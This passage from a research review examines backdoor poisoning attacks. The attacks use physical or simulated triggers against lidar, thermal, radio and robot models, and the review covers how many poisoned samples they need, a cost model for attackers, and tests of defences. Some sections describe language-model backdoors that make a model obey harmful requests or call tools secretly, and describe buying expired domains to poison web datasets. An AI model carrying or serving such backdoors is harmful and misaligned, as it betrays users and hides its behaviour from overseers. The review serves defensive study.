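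The small number of test recordings limits how well the results support the claim that accurate reflectance is what makes the attack transfer. On MVX-Net, the attack succeeded 95.91% of the time with modelled intensity, 91.83% with random intensities, 81.63% with no intensity and 79.59% with a fixed value of 0.5. If the test had 49 recordings, modelled intensity produced 47 successes and random intensities produced 45. Varying the intensity therefore worked almost as well as modelling it, although a fixed wrong value was no better than none. Varying the trigger's size and appearance likewise made backdoors in camera images more robust.

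A comparison of real panels made from different materials also raises doubts about the model. Titanium dioxide succeeded 95.91% of the time, copper 78.43% and aluminium 37.25%, while three paper versions reached 46–51%. The formula had given aluminium and copper nearly the same score and ranked both above paper, but aluminium did worst. This may be partly because the detector had trained on simulated titanium dioxide, so the test may have measured how closely each material resembled it. Even so, the formula identified a good material but did not reliably predict how the others would perform.

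The success rate of about 50% with a panel made of paper suggests that any flat panel of the right shape has some effect. Testing a detector with no backdoor on the same recordings would show how much of that effect is unrelated to poisoning.

The attack required poisoning a fairly large share of the training data. With 5% of the scans poisoned, it succeeded 70% of the time on VoxelNet and 65% on MVX-Net. Making the car disappear, instead of shrinking its box, worked 95% of the time on VoxelNet but only 58% on MVX-Net, which can also rely on a camera image of the car.

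### Points that no lidar recorded

Parsons and Li (2026), in *MIRAGE*, consider an attacker who leaves an object in the street and waits for a data-collection vehicle to drive past. The object appears on or near a car, and the annotators correctly label the car, so the attack is clean-label. A model trained on this data should later mistake a pedestrian or cyclist carrying the same object for a car.

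Parsons and Li designed the object by moving 250 points around until a detector they had trained reported a car at that spot. They then added the points to 16 of 3,260 training scans (0.5%). After training on these data, a different detector, PointPillars, reported a car in place of 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists with the trigger. The rate was 42% when a cluster of random points of the same size replaced the designed object in both training and testing.

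With either cluster present, the detector recognised almost no pedestrians or cyclists, even when it did not report them as cars. This may be partly because a dense clump of extra points can hide a person from any detector, with or without a backdoor.

The advantage of the designed points was less clear on a second detector, SECOND, which Parsons and Li tested with a 10% injection rate and a looser definition of success. When they counted even low-confidence detections, the random cluster had the higher success rate, at 56.5% against 47.5%. When they required a confidence of at least 0.5, the designed cluster did better, at 25.5% against 8%.

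All these tests added points to existing scans, for both training and testing. Parsons and Li present the work as a simulation-based proof of feasibility and leave physical tests to future work. The physics of their scans is also simpler than in MOBA, because the method only adds points, whereas a solid object would also block some of the points behind it.

The method also copies the 250 designed points to make 1,000 and inserts all of them regardless of distance, although a real lidar would record far fewer on a distant object. In MOBA, leaving out the adjustment for distance lowered performance by 5 to 16 percentage points.

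Parsons and Li argue that someone could build such a trigger from small reflectors on a thin frame, and they include a drawing of one with 30 reflectors, about 40 centimetres across, meant to hide a cyclist from the detector. The version that scored 73% started as a sphere two metres across, and in their tests smaller spheres were much worse at making the detector label people as cars. The 73% therefore measures what a detector can learn from such points, and it is not known whether an object someone could build would produce them.

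### Heat from a hidden heater

A warm object gives off its own signal, so a thermal trigger doesn't depend on reflection. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) combined an electric heater with an ordinary-looking sign to attack detectors that find cars in thermal images. The attacker can switch the backdoor on or off by changing the sign's temperature remotely, with no visible change to the scene.

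To draw the sign into existing images, Yin and colleagues had to know how bright it would look at a given temperature. They measured the temperatures that corresponded to different brightness levels in several thermal images and fitted a curve:

$$p = 1.4221\times 10^{-4}\,T^4 - 15.476$$

Here *p* is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 to 255. The fourth power comes from the physics of thermal radiation, which uses absolute temperature, but these constants give sensible brightness values only if *T* is in degrees Celsius, between about 18 and 37. The curve is therefore best understood as an interpolation between measurements from one camera. It should work well within that temperature range, but there is no reason to trust it outside the range or for another camera.

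With the curve, they could represent a heated sign as a block of uniform grey. They added such blocks to images in a public set of 13,460 thermal images and trained detectors to report the marked cars as people. With 20% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on up to 98.21% of cars in edited test images. The rate was 85% with 2% poisoned and 53% with 1%.

They then filmed the real heater from a moving vehicle in a car park and from a fixed position at the roadside, which gave them 960 images with the trigger. In these tests the attack succeeded up to 98.38% of the time.

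The two highest figures, 98.21% and 98.38%, come from separate experiments, so they aren't evidence of almost perfect transfer from the grey blocks to the real heater. The detectors in the second experiment appear to have trained on physically collected poisoned samples, taken from recordings of the heater. Their training and test images also seem to come from the same videos, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Yin and colleagues could have tested transfer with the data they had, by training a detector on the grey blocks and testing it on the footage of the heater.

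The study is more informative about controlling the backdoor by temperature. At first, signs at the wrong temperature still activated it more than half the time. To reduce this, Yin and colleagues added correctly labelled images of signs at those temperatures, much as Wenger and colleagues had added photographs of other bandanas. Signs at the wrong temperature then activated the backdoor on only 6–9% of cars in the real footage.

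### An amplifier made of equations

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* tests its attack only in simulation, despite the word "physical" in its title. The attacker drives the transmitter's amplifier too hard, and the resulting distortion in the radio signal serves as the trigger. In the experiments, the amplifier is a formula that leaves weak signals unchanged and cuts stronger ones down to a fixed limit. The 10,000 signals, the noise and the fading on the way to the receiver are also simulated. With 5% of the signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time.

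The formula probably makes the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice. To activate the backdoor, the attacker trains a neural network to predict the amplifier's distortion, then transmits a copy of that distortion alongside someone else's signal. A network can easily learn the formula because it only cuts off strong signals. A real amplifier's distortion can also depend on its temperature, the signal's frequency and what the amplifier has just transmitted, which would make the copy less accurate. A test with a real amplifier would show how much this matters.

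### Robots that learn in a simulator

Robots are often trained on simulated data. Reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error, usually happens in a simulator because it involves too many attempts and collisions to be practical on most real robots. Simulated poisoned samples don't stand out in this training data because the clean samples are simulated too.

The clearest test on a real machine is by Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*. They trained a navigation program in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, with a simulated camera and lidar set up like those of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. When the robot encountered the patch, it was supposed to turn left, turn right, stop or drive straight on towards an obstacle.

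No real camera recorded the patch during training, yet the attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials on the real robot. With a second training algorithm, the rate was 76.3%. Three earlier attacks, trained with the same share of poisoned data, succeeded in between 12% and 57% of trials. When the patch was absent, robots with the backdoor reached their goal in 89.1% and 90.7% of trials, compared with 91.1% and 93.4% for robots without the backdoor.

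The patch was not a fixed picture. A diffusion model drew many versions of it during training, and the software then varied their size, tilt, colour and brightness and covered parts of some of them. The attack also poisoned only the moments that mattered most to the robot's learning. Huang and colleagues removed each of these features in turn and repeated the test on the real robot with the first algorithm:

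| Version of the attack | Real attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 83.5% |
| One fixed patch | 43.4% |
| No random changes to the patch | 56.7% |
| Poisoned moments chosen at random | 51.6% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the fixed patch's failure to the lidar. The attacker can change what the camera records but not the lidar readings, so the same patch appears alongside different readings each time. Another explanation is that the varied patches prepared the robot for the differences between a simulated camera and a real one. Repeating the test on a robot with only a camera would help distinguish between these explanations.

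Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only alter a small fraction of the training data, but their method requires someone who can run the training or tamper with it. It adds a term to the training objective and trains the patch generator alongside the robot's program.

The paper tested one type of robot indoors among stationary obstacles and does not give the number of trials. It also does not report the attack's success rate in the simulator, so readers cannot tell how much the rate drops on the real robot. It does not report how often a robot with no backdoor happens to turn, stop or drive straight on at the patch.

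Robot arms more often learn from demonstrations. Many now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested backdoored versions of these models on a real Franka arm, with 200 trials for each evaluation. The arm completed the attacker's whole sequence of actions, such as putting a piece of fried chicken in a bin, 50% of the time on average. The rate was higher in simulation, but the real arm succeeded at its ordinary tasks only 60% of the time, so much of the shortfall may come from the arm's general unreliability.

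Training a robot arm to work at a particular table usually requires demonstrations recorded on that arm, so *AttackVLA* is good evidence that a real arm can have a backdoor but weaker evidence that simulated demonstrations can plant one. The wheeled robot is a much better test of the second claim because it was trained entirely in a simulator.

### What calibration can settle

Of these studies, only those of the panel and the floor patch clearly trained with a simulated trigger and tested with a real one. Both attacks transferred well, and neither relied on measurements of the trigger itself. For the panel, Chaturvedi and colleagues took reflectance values from optical databases, while the floor patch attack relied on variation. The thermal study was the only one to calibrate its synthetic trigger against measurements, but it did not test whether the backdoor transferred.

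A simulated trigger can therefore work without accurate calibration if it varies enough during training, as was the case with edited images. This is probably why random lidar intensities worked. A single fixed value has to be close to the real one because there is no variation to make up for an error.

Calibration makes a claim of transfer more credible when nobody has tested the real trigger. A few recordings of the real object at different distances and angles can show whether its signal falls within the simulated range. For MIRAGE, even one lidar scan of a prototype would show how many returns it produces and whether they resemble the 1,000 simulated points. For the radio attack, measuring one real amplifier would show how far its distortion departs from the formula.

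Measurements can also help explain a failure. The MOBA formula gave aluminium and copper almost the same score, but the attack succeeded about twice as often with the copper panel. Measuring how strongly each panel reflected the lidar's pulses would show whether the formula was wrong about aluminium or the detector had learned something other than brightness.

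## What samples, labour and access cost an attacker

Researchers who make synthetic samples usually justify them by the cost of collecting real ones, but most don't give a figure. The few published prices cover the cheapest part of the attack.

### The few published prices

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* used a plain blue T-shirt as its trigger, bought from a Chinese online shop for about $3.50. Bi and colleagues cut their radar reflectors with scissors from aluminium sheets that cost a few dollars each.

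Neither price helps an attacker choose between collected and synthetic samples, because both routes need the real object in the end. The two routes differ in labour, equipment and time, which the papers describe but rarely price. The T-shirt team made 552 training images and 19 test videos. They had to gather a group of people, film them in different places, and then draw and label boxes around several objects in each frame. They call this time- and labour-intensive but report no hours or wages. Yang and colleagues also call collection costly, without giving a sum. Bi and colleagues don't price their radar or their computer, which had two high-end graphics cards.

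Dao and colleagues collected 13,134 face pictures in a month, or about 650 per working day. As a rough estimate, an attacker working at that pace would need about two hours to take the 143 poisoned photographs behind a 25% injection rate in Wenger's dataset. Finding willing people and suitable places would add time, but it is still a small job.

For synthetic samples, the clearest published figure is the 75 seconds that Bi and colleagues needed to simulate one gesture. A thousand gestures would take about 21 hours. A person could push a hand towards a radar much faster, but the simulation can run overnight without a person or a radar. The figure leaves out the work of building the simulator, which is probably the larger part of the effort, though the attacker does it only once, however many samples follow. Image editing is similar, because someone has to set up the editor and the checks that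 reject bad pictures, but each picture after that takes little extra work.

Researchers also often mention the burden of ethics approval. The T-shirt team obtained informed consent from student volunteers and obscured their faces, and Yang and colleagues describe the approval process as time-consuming. A criminal does none of this work, so papers may overstate the effort an attacker needs to collect samples.

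Cost estimates may also leave out risks that only a criminal faces. Friends who pose for poisoned photographs know about the plan, and their faces stay in the victim's dataset as evidence. An attacker who edits pictures of strangers avoids both risks, but nobody has published an estimate of what that is worth.

### Sixty-five thousand photographs

Yang and colleagues give the best-known estimate of the collection burden, at 65,000 photographs. That is 5% of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images, and they call taking that many "impractical and impossible for most adversaries".

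The multiplication is correct. At the pace of Dao and colleagues, 65,000 photographs would take about five months. Access to the subjects would be a bigger obstacle than time, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are wild animals. An even spread would require 65 photographs of each animal beside a tennis ball.

The 5% figure is the weak point, because using it assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training set, however large the set is. Experiments have succeeded at very different rates, and the choice of rate greatly changes the answer. Dao and colleagues needed 0.29% for sunglasses, which would mean about 3,800 pictures in a set the size of ImageNet. In *CIS-BA*, where the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, the attack's success on one test video levelled off once the rate passed 0.9%, which would mean 11,700 pictures in a set of that size.

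Poisoning a fixed 5% of the training set would also be a poor plan for the attacker. An average ImageNet class has about 1,300 pictures, so if all 65,000 poisoned photographs carried the same false label, they would outnumber the genuine pictures in that class by 50 to 1.

Researchers still commonly choose poisoning rates this way. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested rates of 5%, 10% and 20% on two sets of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained on 8,000 images from each, so 5% meant 400 poisoned images, less than a hundredth of the ImageNet figure for the same rate. At 5%, the attack already succeeded on at least 96.67% of triggered images, so the experiment does not show how few poisoned images would have been enough. It also does not show whether a larger training set would have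 needed more.

### Whether the share or the count matters

The strongest evidence against the idea that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so the clean data grew from about 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, which was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

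The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the effect of the extra clean data. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. In a separate test, they trained a model to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

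Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. However, for each poisoned example they always included one in which a harmful request without the trigger was refused. These refusals opposed the backdoor most directly, and they stayed in proportion to the poison while data on other subjects grew a hundredfold. In Chen's face recogniser, too, genuine pictures of the target mattered far more than pictures of other people.

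A near-constant count can still be higher than 250 for some backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes language-model agents, which act by calling software tools, call a tool secretly. In 161 training runs on one model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. Backdoors often worked from about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not stop them from working, although the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181.

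The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. In successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 models misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was liable to activate without its trigger. An attacker against this model therefore needed enough poisoned examples to plant the backdoor, but no more than the number of clean ones.

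### Count and share in image models

In the closest image experiment, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. They pasted a small checkerboard patch onto 300 of the 3 million training pictures and gave those pictures captions describing the attacker's target. The trained model gave the target label to half of the test pictures with the patch.

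They then kept the number of poisoned pictures fixed and changed the size of the training set. Training hundreds of models to measure success rates would have taken too much computation, so they measured the similarity the model computed between pairs of pictures with the patch, which closely tracks the success rate. With 300 poisoned pictures, the effect was almost the same whether the set had 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75, the effect held up to about a million pictures and then weakened. The number of poisoned pictures needed seems to rise slowly with the size of the dataset, so a somewhat larger number can remain effective over a wide range of sizes.

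Another experiment by Carlini and Terzis suggests that the threshold would be higher for a real object. Their tests of dataset size always put the patch in the same corner. When they placed it randomly instead, 75 poisoned pictures had almost no effect, though 75 with the patch in a fixed corner had a clear effect. Above about 300 pictures, random placement worked better than the fixed corner. A model evidently needs more examples to learn a trigger that moves, and a tennis ball also varies in size, angle and lighting. The language-model experiments had no such variation, since every poisoned document contained the same string of text.

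A fixed number of poisoned samples can also become insufficient as the task grows. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an attack intended to let an attacker choose any class as the target. With 12,000 poisoned images, it succeeded 99.73% of the time on a version of ImageNet with 2,000 classes, 91.75% with 4,000 and 47.31% with 6,000. A simpler attack's success rate fell from 99.98% with 2,000 classes to 0.03% with 4,000. The larger datasets had more pictures as well as more classes, so either could have contributed to these declines. But the attacker was also spreading the same 12,000 images over more targets, with six per class in the smallest version and two in the largest. This problem does not arise in the sunglasses attack, which has one target.

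Results for newer vision-language models are mixed and are reported as poisoning rates. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three attacks worked when 1% of the training data was poisoned but failed completely at 0.1%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that had done poorly at 1% all worked well at about 5%. Very small amounts of poison can therefore fail, and the minimum depends on the trigger. Neither test varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed, so they do not show whether an attack needs a minimum share or a minimum number of poisoned samples.

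### What the theory predicts

In the model by Seddik and Seddik of a neuron that learns its own features, an attack's success depends on the poisoned share multiplied by the fourth power of the trigger's strength. If *m* samples out of *n* are poisoned and *m* is small, the strength α needed for a given success rate therefore follows

$$\alpha \propto \left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{1/4}$$

If the attacker keeps the same 250 poisoned samples while the clean data grow twentyfold, the trigger has to be only about 2.1 times as strong. This explains part of what Souly and colleagues found.

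If the strength of the trigger can't change, however, the formula requires *n*/*m* to stay the same, so twenty times as much clean data requires twenty times as many poisoned samples, not a constant number. A physical trigger is close to this case. Taken literally, the theory therefore supports the fixed share that Yang and colleagues assumed, but not their choice of 5%.

Real training may not follow the formula, which describes a model that has found the best possible fit to unlimited data. Networks learn in many steps, each based on a small batch of examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data before it learns a backdoor, because packing more poisoned samples into each batch increased the total number needed. If they are right, clean batches in between may do little to erase what the model has learned, although the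 language-switching backdoor did slowly weaken when training continued on clean data alone.

The question is still open for physical triggers. In the nearest test, Wenger and colleagues added 65 public figures to their ten volunteers, but this changed the number of people as well as the number of pictures. A direct test would add one fixed set of photographs of people in sunglasses to clean sets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million faces, and keep the number of genuine pictures of the target the same. The figure of 250 is a result about text and the figure of 65,000 is calculated from an assumption, so neither has been tested for physical triggers.

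### A simple model of cost

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, argue that research should take account of cost, since attackers will act only if they expect to gain more than they spend. The costs discussed so far fit into one sum:

$$C = F + cm + A + L$$

The attacker's total cost is *C* = *F* + *cm* + *A* + *L*, where *F* is the set-up cost, *c* is the cost of each of the *m* samples, *A* is the cost of access to the training data, and *L* is the expected loss from being caught. *L* is the probability of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss, including the wasted work.

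The following prices are invented, because no published study gives enough real ones. Suppose collecting costs 200 to set up and 2 for each photograph. Editing costs 500 to set up, since someone has to get the software working, but only 0.05 for each picture. If access and the risk of being caught are the same for both, they cancel out, and the two routes cost the same when

$$200+2m=500+0.05m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{300}{1.95}\approx 154$$

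Collecting is cheaper below 154 samples, and editing is cheaper above it.

Edited samples may be less effective than photographs, as the losses with real triggers in earlier experiments suggest. Suppose the attacker needs two edited pictures to match the effect of one photograph. Editing then costs 500 + 0.1*m*, where *m* is the number of photographs replaced, and the break-even point rises only from 154 to 158 because each edited picture costs so little.

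With the same invented prices, the table shows how much depends on the number of samples an attack requires:

| Photographs needed | Collecting | Editing, same number | Editing, twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 260 | 501.50 | 503 |
| 154 | 508 | 507.70 | 515.40 |
| 250 | 700 | 512.50 | 525 |
| 65,000 | 130,200 | 3,750 | 7,000 |

Whether a physical attack needs a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of samples affects both its total cost and the choice between editing images and taking new photographs. If an attack on a dataset the size of ImageNet needed 65,000 samples, editing would cost a small fraction of what collecting does. If 30 photographs were enough, as they were for sunglasses in Dao's smaller dataset, the attacker would do better to take them.

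The risk of being caught can change this result. Suppose each sample that the attacker plants adds an expected loss *k*, because each one is another chance for someone to notice. Collecting now costs 200 + 2*m* + *km*. Editing with twice as many samples costs 500 + 0.1*m* + 2*km*, and the break-even point becomes

$$m=\frac{300}{1.9-k}$$

At *k* = 1, editing is worthwhile only if the attacker needs the equivalent of at least 333 photographs, and at *k* = 1.5 the threshold rises to 750. At *k* = 1.9 or more, editing is never worthwhile, because the extra risk cancels everything the attacker saves on each picture.

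The word "never" depends on the assumption that the expected loss grows linearly. Being caught a second time adds little to the loss, so the growth must eventually slow, and the assumption is a good guide only while the chance of discovery is small. For example, suppose a reviewer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each sample and discovery costs the attacker 2,000. That gives *k* = 2 for the first few samples, so by the formula editing should never pay. But if the total loss can't exceed 2,000, editing becomes cheaper again above about 388 photographs. By that point both attackers run a large risk, and the one who edits is more likely than not to be caught.

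The result is also sensitive to how many edited pictures it takes to replace one photograph. If the number is *r*, the break-even point is

$$m=\frac{300}{2-0.05r-(r-1)k}$$

When *r* is ten edited pictures per photograph, editing stops being worthwhile once *k* reaches about 0.17, compared with 1.9 when *r* is two. When *r* is forty, editing isn't worthwhile even without any risk, because forty edited pictures cost as much as one photograph. No experiment has measured *r*, and the 35-fold gap between the two tennis-ball attacks is too crude a comparison to estimate it from. Measuring *r* would tell us more about the economics of these attacks than finding a more exact price for a T-shirt.

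### What raises the price for the attacker

A defender can raise the cost of each sample or of getting any sample into the training data. For example, a buyer of training pictures might ask for a short video around each one, or have a reviewer compare every picture with its label. Both make each submission slower or riskier, so they act like *k* in the formula and reduce the advantage of synthetic samples when the attacker relies on sending many.

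If one edited picture is as effective as one photograph, such a burden affects both equally and leaves the break-even point at 154. Only a check that edited pictures are less likely to pass would then favour using photographs. At the invented prices, adding 1.95 to the cost of each edited picture and nothing to the cost of a photograph would remove the saving from editing. Tests of defences would have to establish whether detectors can distinguish the two reliably enough to have this effect.

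A company can control access by verifying who its contributors are, buying only from suppliers under contract, or confirming that files have not changed since someone reviewed them. These measures raise *A* by the same amount for both attackers, so they do not affect which kind of sample is cheaper, but they can make the whole attack cost more than it is worth. They also do not depend on recognising a poisoned picture, which is an advantage against collected samples because those are real photographs.

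Honest contributors also bear the cost of checks. Chen and colleagues planted about 50 poisoned pictures among some 600,000. A check that cost one cent per picture would cost $6,000 in total and add only 50 cents to the attacker's bill. It would be worth the money only if it created a real risk of discovery. Discovery is harder with object detectors, where one picture may contain dozens of boxes and only one may be wrong. The T-shirt team points out that auditing such data is costly and that a small amount of poison can pass for ordinary labelling mistakes.

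### What access has cost in practice

The best real price in this field is for access. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied large public collections that contain only web addresses and captions, so users have to download the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names have since expired, and anyone can buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses. People who download the collection later receive pictures that its creators never saw.

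Carlini and colleagues calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, would have cost at most $60 a year at 2023 prices. That is around 40,000 images, at less than a fifth of a cent each a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten collections the researchers studied. The percentages were higher for older collections because more of their domains had expired.

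The three oldest collections contained pictures of faces labelled with names. They were much smaller, so the same $1,000 would have bought only hundreds to a few thousand pictures in each, at a far higher price per picture than in the larger collections. Even a few hundred is more than the 30 pictures that Dao and colleagues used for sunglasses.

An attacker who buys an address in the collection controls the picture there but not its caption or name, which stays as the collection's creators published it. The attacker therefore can't attach the senior employee's name to a picture unless the collection already contains that name at an address the attacker can buy. Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning could work under this restriction by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it. The trained model then misclassified a particular chosen picture 60% of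 the time. The attack targeted single pictures and used no trigger, so it shows that poisoning a tiny share of a huge collection can have an effect, but not that it can plant a physical backdoor.

Researchers bought a few domains that each public dataset linked to, served no images from them and counted the requests. They did not poison the data, but the counts showed that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

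The proposed remedy requires few resources. The creators of a collection publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does, and the downloader rejects any file that does not match its hash. Six of the ten collections adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers, though three large collections released in 2023 still had none. The checks block both synthetic and collected samples from entering by this route. They can also reject pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as when a site resizes them, and they do not protect against pictures that were already poisoned when the creators made their list.

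Most companies do not train on such collections alone. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data were publicly accessible. Only 4.7% said outsiders could reach both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, as a backdoor attack normally requires.

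For a physical trigger, the second condition is easier to meet than the survey suggests. An attacker who wears sunglasses at a door does not need permission to submit files to the face recogniser, because the camera takes the picture. The 6.6% is therefore closer to the relevant figure for direct access.

Indirect access is more common. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1% adapted models that someone else had trained, and such a model can already contain a backdoor. To plant one this way, an attacker has to poison the original model's training data or control its training, and the backdoor then has to survive the customer's own training.

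Grosse and colleagues also compared the assumptions in research with practice. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the rest altered less. In the survey, few companies took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, and most took either less or much more. They conclude that many papers assume an attacker with unrealistic access.

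This criticism is fair for attacks that must poison a large share of the training set, but weaker if a fixed number of samples is enough. If a company takes 1% of its million training pictures from the web, an outsider might influence up to 10,000 of them. That is far too few for an attack that requires 10% of the set, but more than enough for one that requires a few hundred pictures.

The survey relied on what respondents said about their own companies, and the researchers recruited these respondents through social media, online groups and personal contacts. Only about one in ten worked in the car industry, where many of the physical attacks would apply. The survey figures date from 2023, and companies may since have changed where they get their data.

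### Known attacks outside research

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, so they looked for signs of one by searching two collections for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. In the smaller collection, the closest match was a domain owned by a company that holds domain names for resale, and it returned an advertisement in place of every picture. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million images had changed in some way, but they found no such domain and nothing malicious among the few thousand images they examined.

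Surveys are another way to find incidents. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners about several threats, including training data altered so that a model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears, and included a made-up attack to check the answers. Grosse and colleagues mention that earlier work with practitioners had reported real cases of poisoning, but they do not describe any as a backdoor with a physical trigger.

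Researchers staged all the physical attacks on face recognisers, road-sign detectors, radar and robots described so far. The search by Carlini and colleagues covered one route into two collections and ended by 2023. A successful attack might also leave little evidence. If a stranger in sunglasses got through a door, the company would have a record of a senior employee arriving and a photograph of someone in sunglasses, and it could easily mistake the attack for an ordinary face-recognition error.

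## Tests of defences against collected and synthetic samples

A company can look for a backdoor in the training pictures, in the finished model, or in the pictures the model receives once it is in use. Researchers developed the best-known defences mainly against digital triggers, such as a small square of pixels in the corner of every poisoned picture. In 2020, Wenger and colleagues tested four of these defences on models whose triggers were photographed objects.

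### What the four defences look for

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures run the training pictures through the model trained on them and examine its activations, the list of numbers to which the network reduces each picture near its output. A backdoored model may identify two pictures as the senior employee for different reasons, one because it shows the employee's face and the other because it shows the sunglasses. Both defences assume that the activations for two such pictures differ.

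Activation Clustering sorts the activations of all pictures with one label into two groups and flags the smaller group as poisoned. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the activations for one label vary most, scores each picture by its squared distance from the average along that direction, and removes the highest-scoring pictures.

Both methods work best when poisoned pictures are a minority within their label. Suppose that every clean picture lies at 0 along the chosen direction and every poisoned one at 1, and that a share *p* of the label's pictures is poisoned. The average is then *p*, and the scores are

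$$\text{clean: } p^2 \qquad\qquad \text{poisoned: } (1-p)^2$$

The poisoned pictures score higher only when *p* is below one half.

Neural Cleanse examines the finished model, using a set of clean pictures. For each label *t*, it searches for a patch that would make the model give that label to any picture, while covering as little of the picture as possible:

$$\min_{M,\Delta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(\theta,\,(1-M)\,x_i+M\Delta,\;t\big)+\lambda\lVert M\rVert$$

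The mask *M* sets where the patch goes, Δ is its pattern, and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small patch. Most labels should need a large patch, but a label with a backdoor may need only a small one because the trigger is a shortcut to it. The method computes an anomaly index, which measures how far the smallest patch is from the typical size across labels, and treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

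STRIP checks each picture as it arrives. It blends the picture with *N* random clean ones and records the model's answers. Blending one ordinary face with many others should make the answer change from blend to blend, but a trigger that stays visible will keep it fixed. STRIP measures the variation as entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y}p_n(y)\log p_n(y)$$

Here *p*<sub>n</sub>(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to label *y* for the *n*th blend. Unusually low entropy suggests a trigger.

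### Results with photographed triggers

Wenger and colleagues tested every trigger except the earrings, at a 25% injection rate, and averaged the results over ten target labels. For Neural Cleanse, the table gives the percentage of backdoored models that it flagged. For the other defences, it gives the percentage of triggered pictures that they detected.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
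|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60 | 44 | 43 | 34 |
| Sunglasses | 10 | 41 | 47 | 41 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0 | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0 | 44 | 48 | 21 |
| White tape | 30 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Bandana | 0 | 45 | 42 | 39 |

Activation Clustering found four or five of every ten poisoned pictures, but its false positive rate was 58–74%. If that rate is the share of clean pictures it flagged, it was more likely to flag a clean picture than a poisoned one. For the STRIP results, the threshold was set to flag 5% of clean inputs.

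Removing the pictures that Spectral Signatures flagged and retraining from scratch lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%. The filter would have left about 80 of the roughly 143 poisoned photographs. In the narrower test by Dao and colleagues, 30 poisoned photographs were enough for the attack to succeed.

Wenger and colleagues blame the triggers' ordinary appearance for the failures. Sunglasses and bandanas resemble things the network already represents, so pictures with and without them activate many of the same neurons. The correlation between the two sets of activations ranged from 0.33 to 0.86. STRIP failed for a different reason. It blends two pictures, and real objects fade in the blend, whereas a bright square of pixels stays visible.

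The high injection rate may also have contributed, because about 77% of the pictures under the target's name were poisoned. At that share, the simple model above gives clean pictures a score of 0.59 and poisoned ones 0.05. Both methods that screen training data would then tend to flag the genuine photographs, however differently the network represented the pictures with sunglasses. Testing the methods on 30 poisoned photographs among several hundred genuine ones would show how much of the failure comes from using real objects.

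### Results with edited and generated triggers

Yang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and STRIP on the models they had trained with synthetic pictures of a tennis ball or a book. They also tried two methods for removing a backdoor, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation. Fine-Pruning deletes the parts of a network that are inactive on clean pictures, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. Neural Attention Distillation first trains a teacher model on a small clean set, then trains the suspect model to attend to the same parts of each picture as the teacher.

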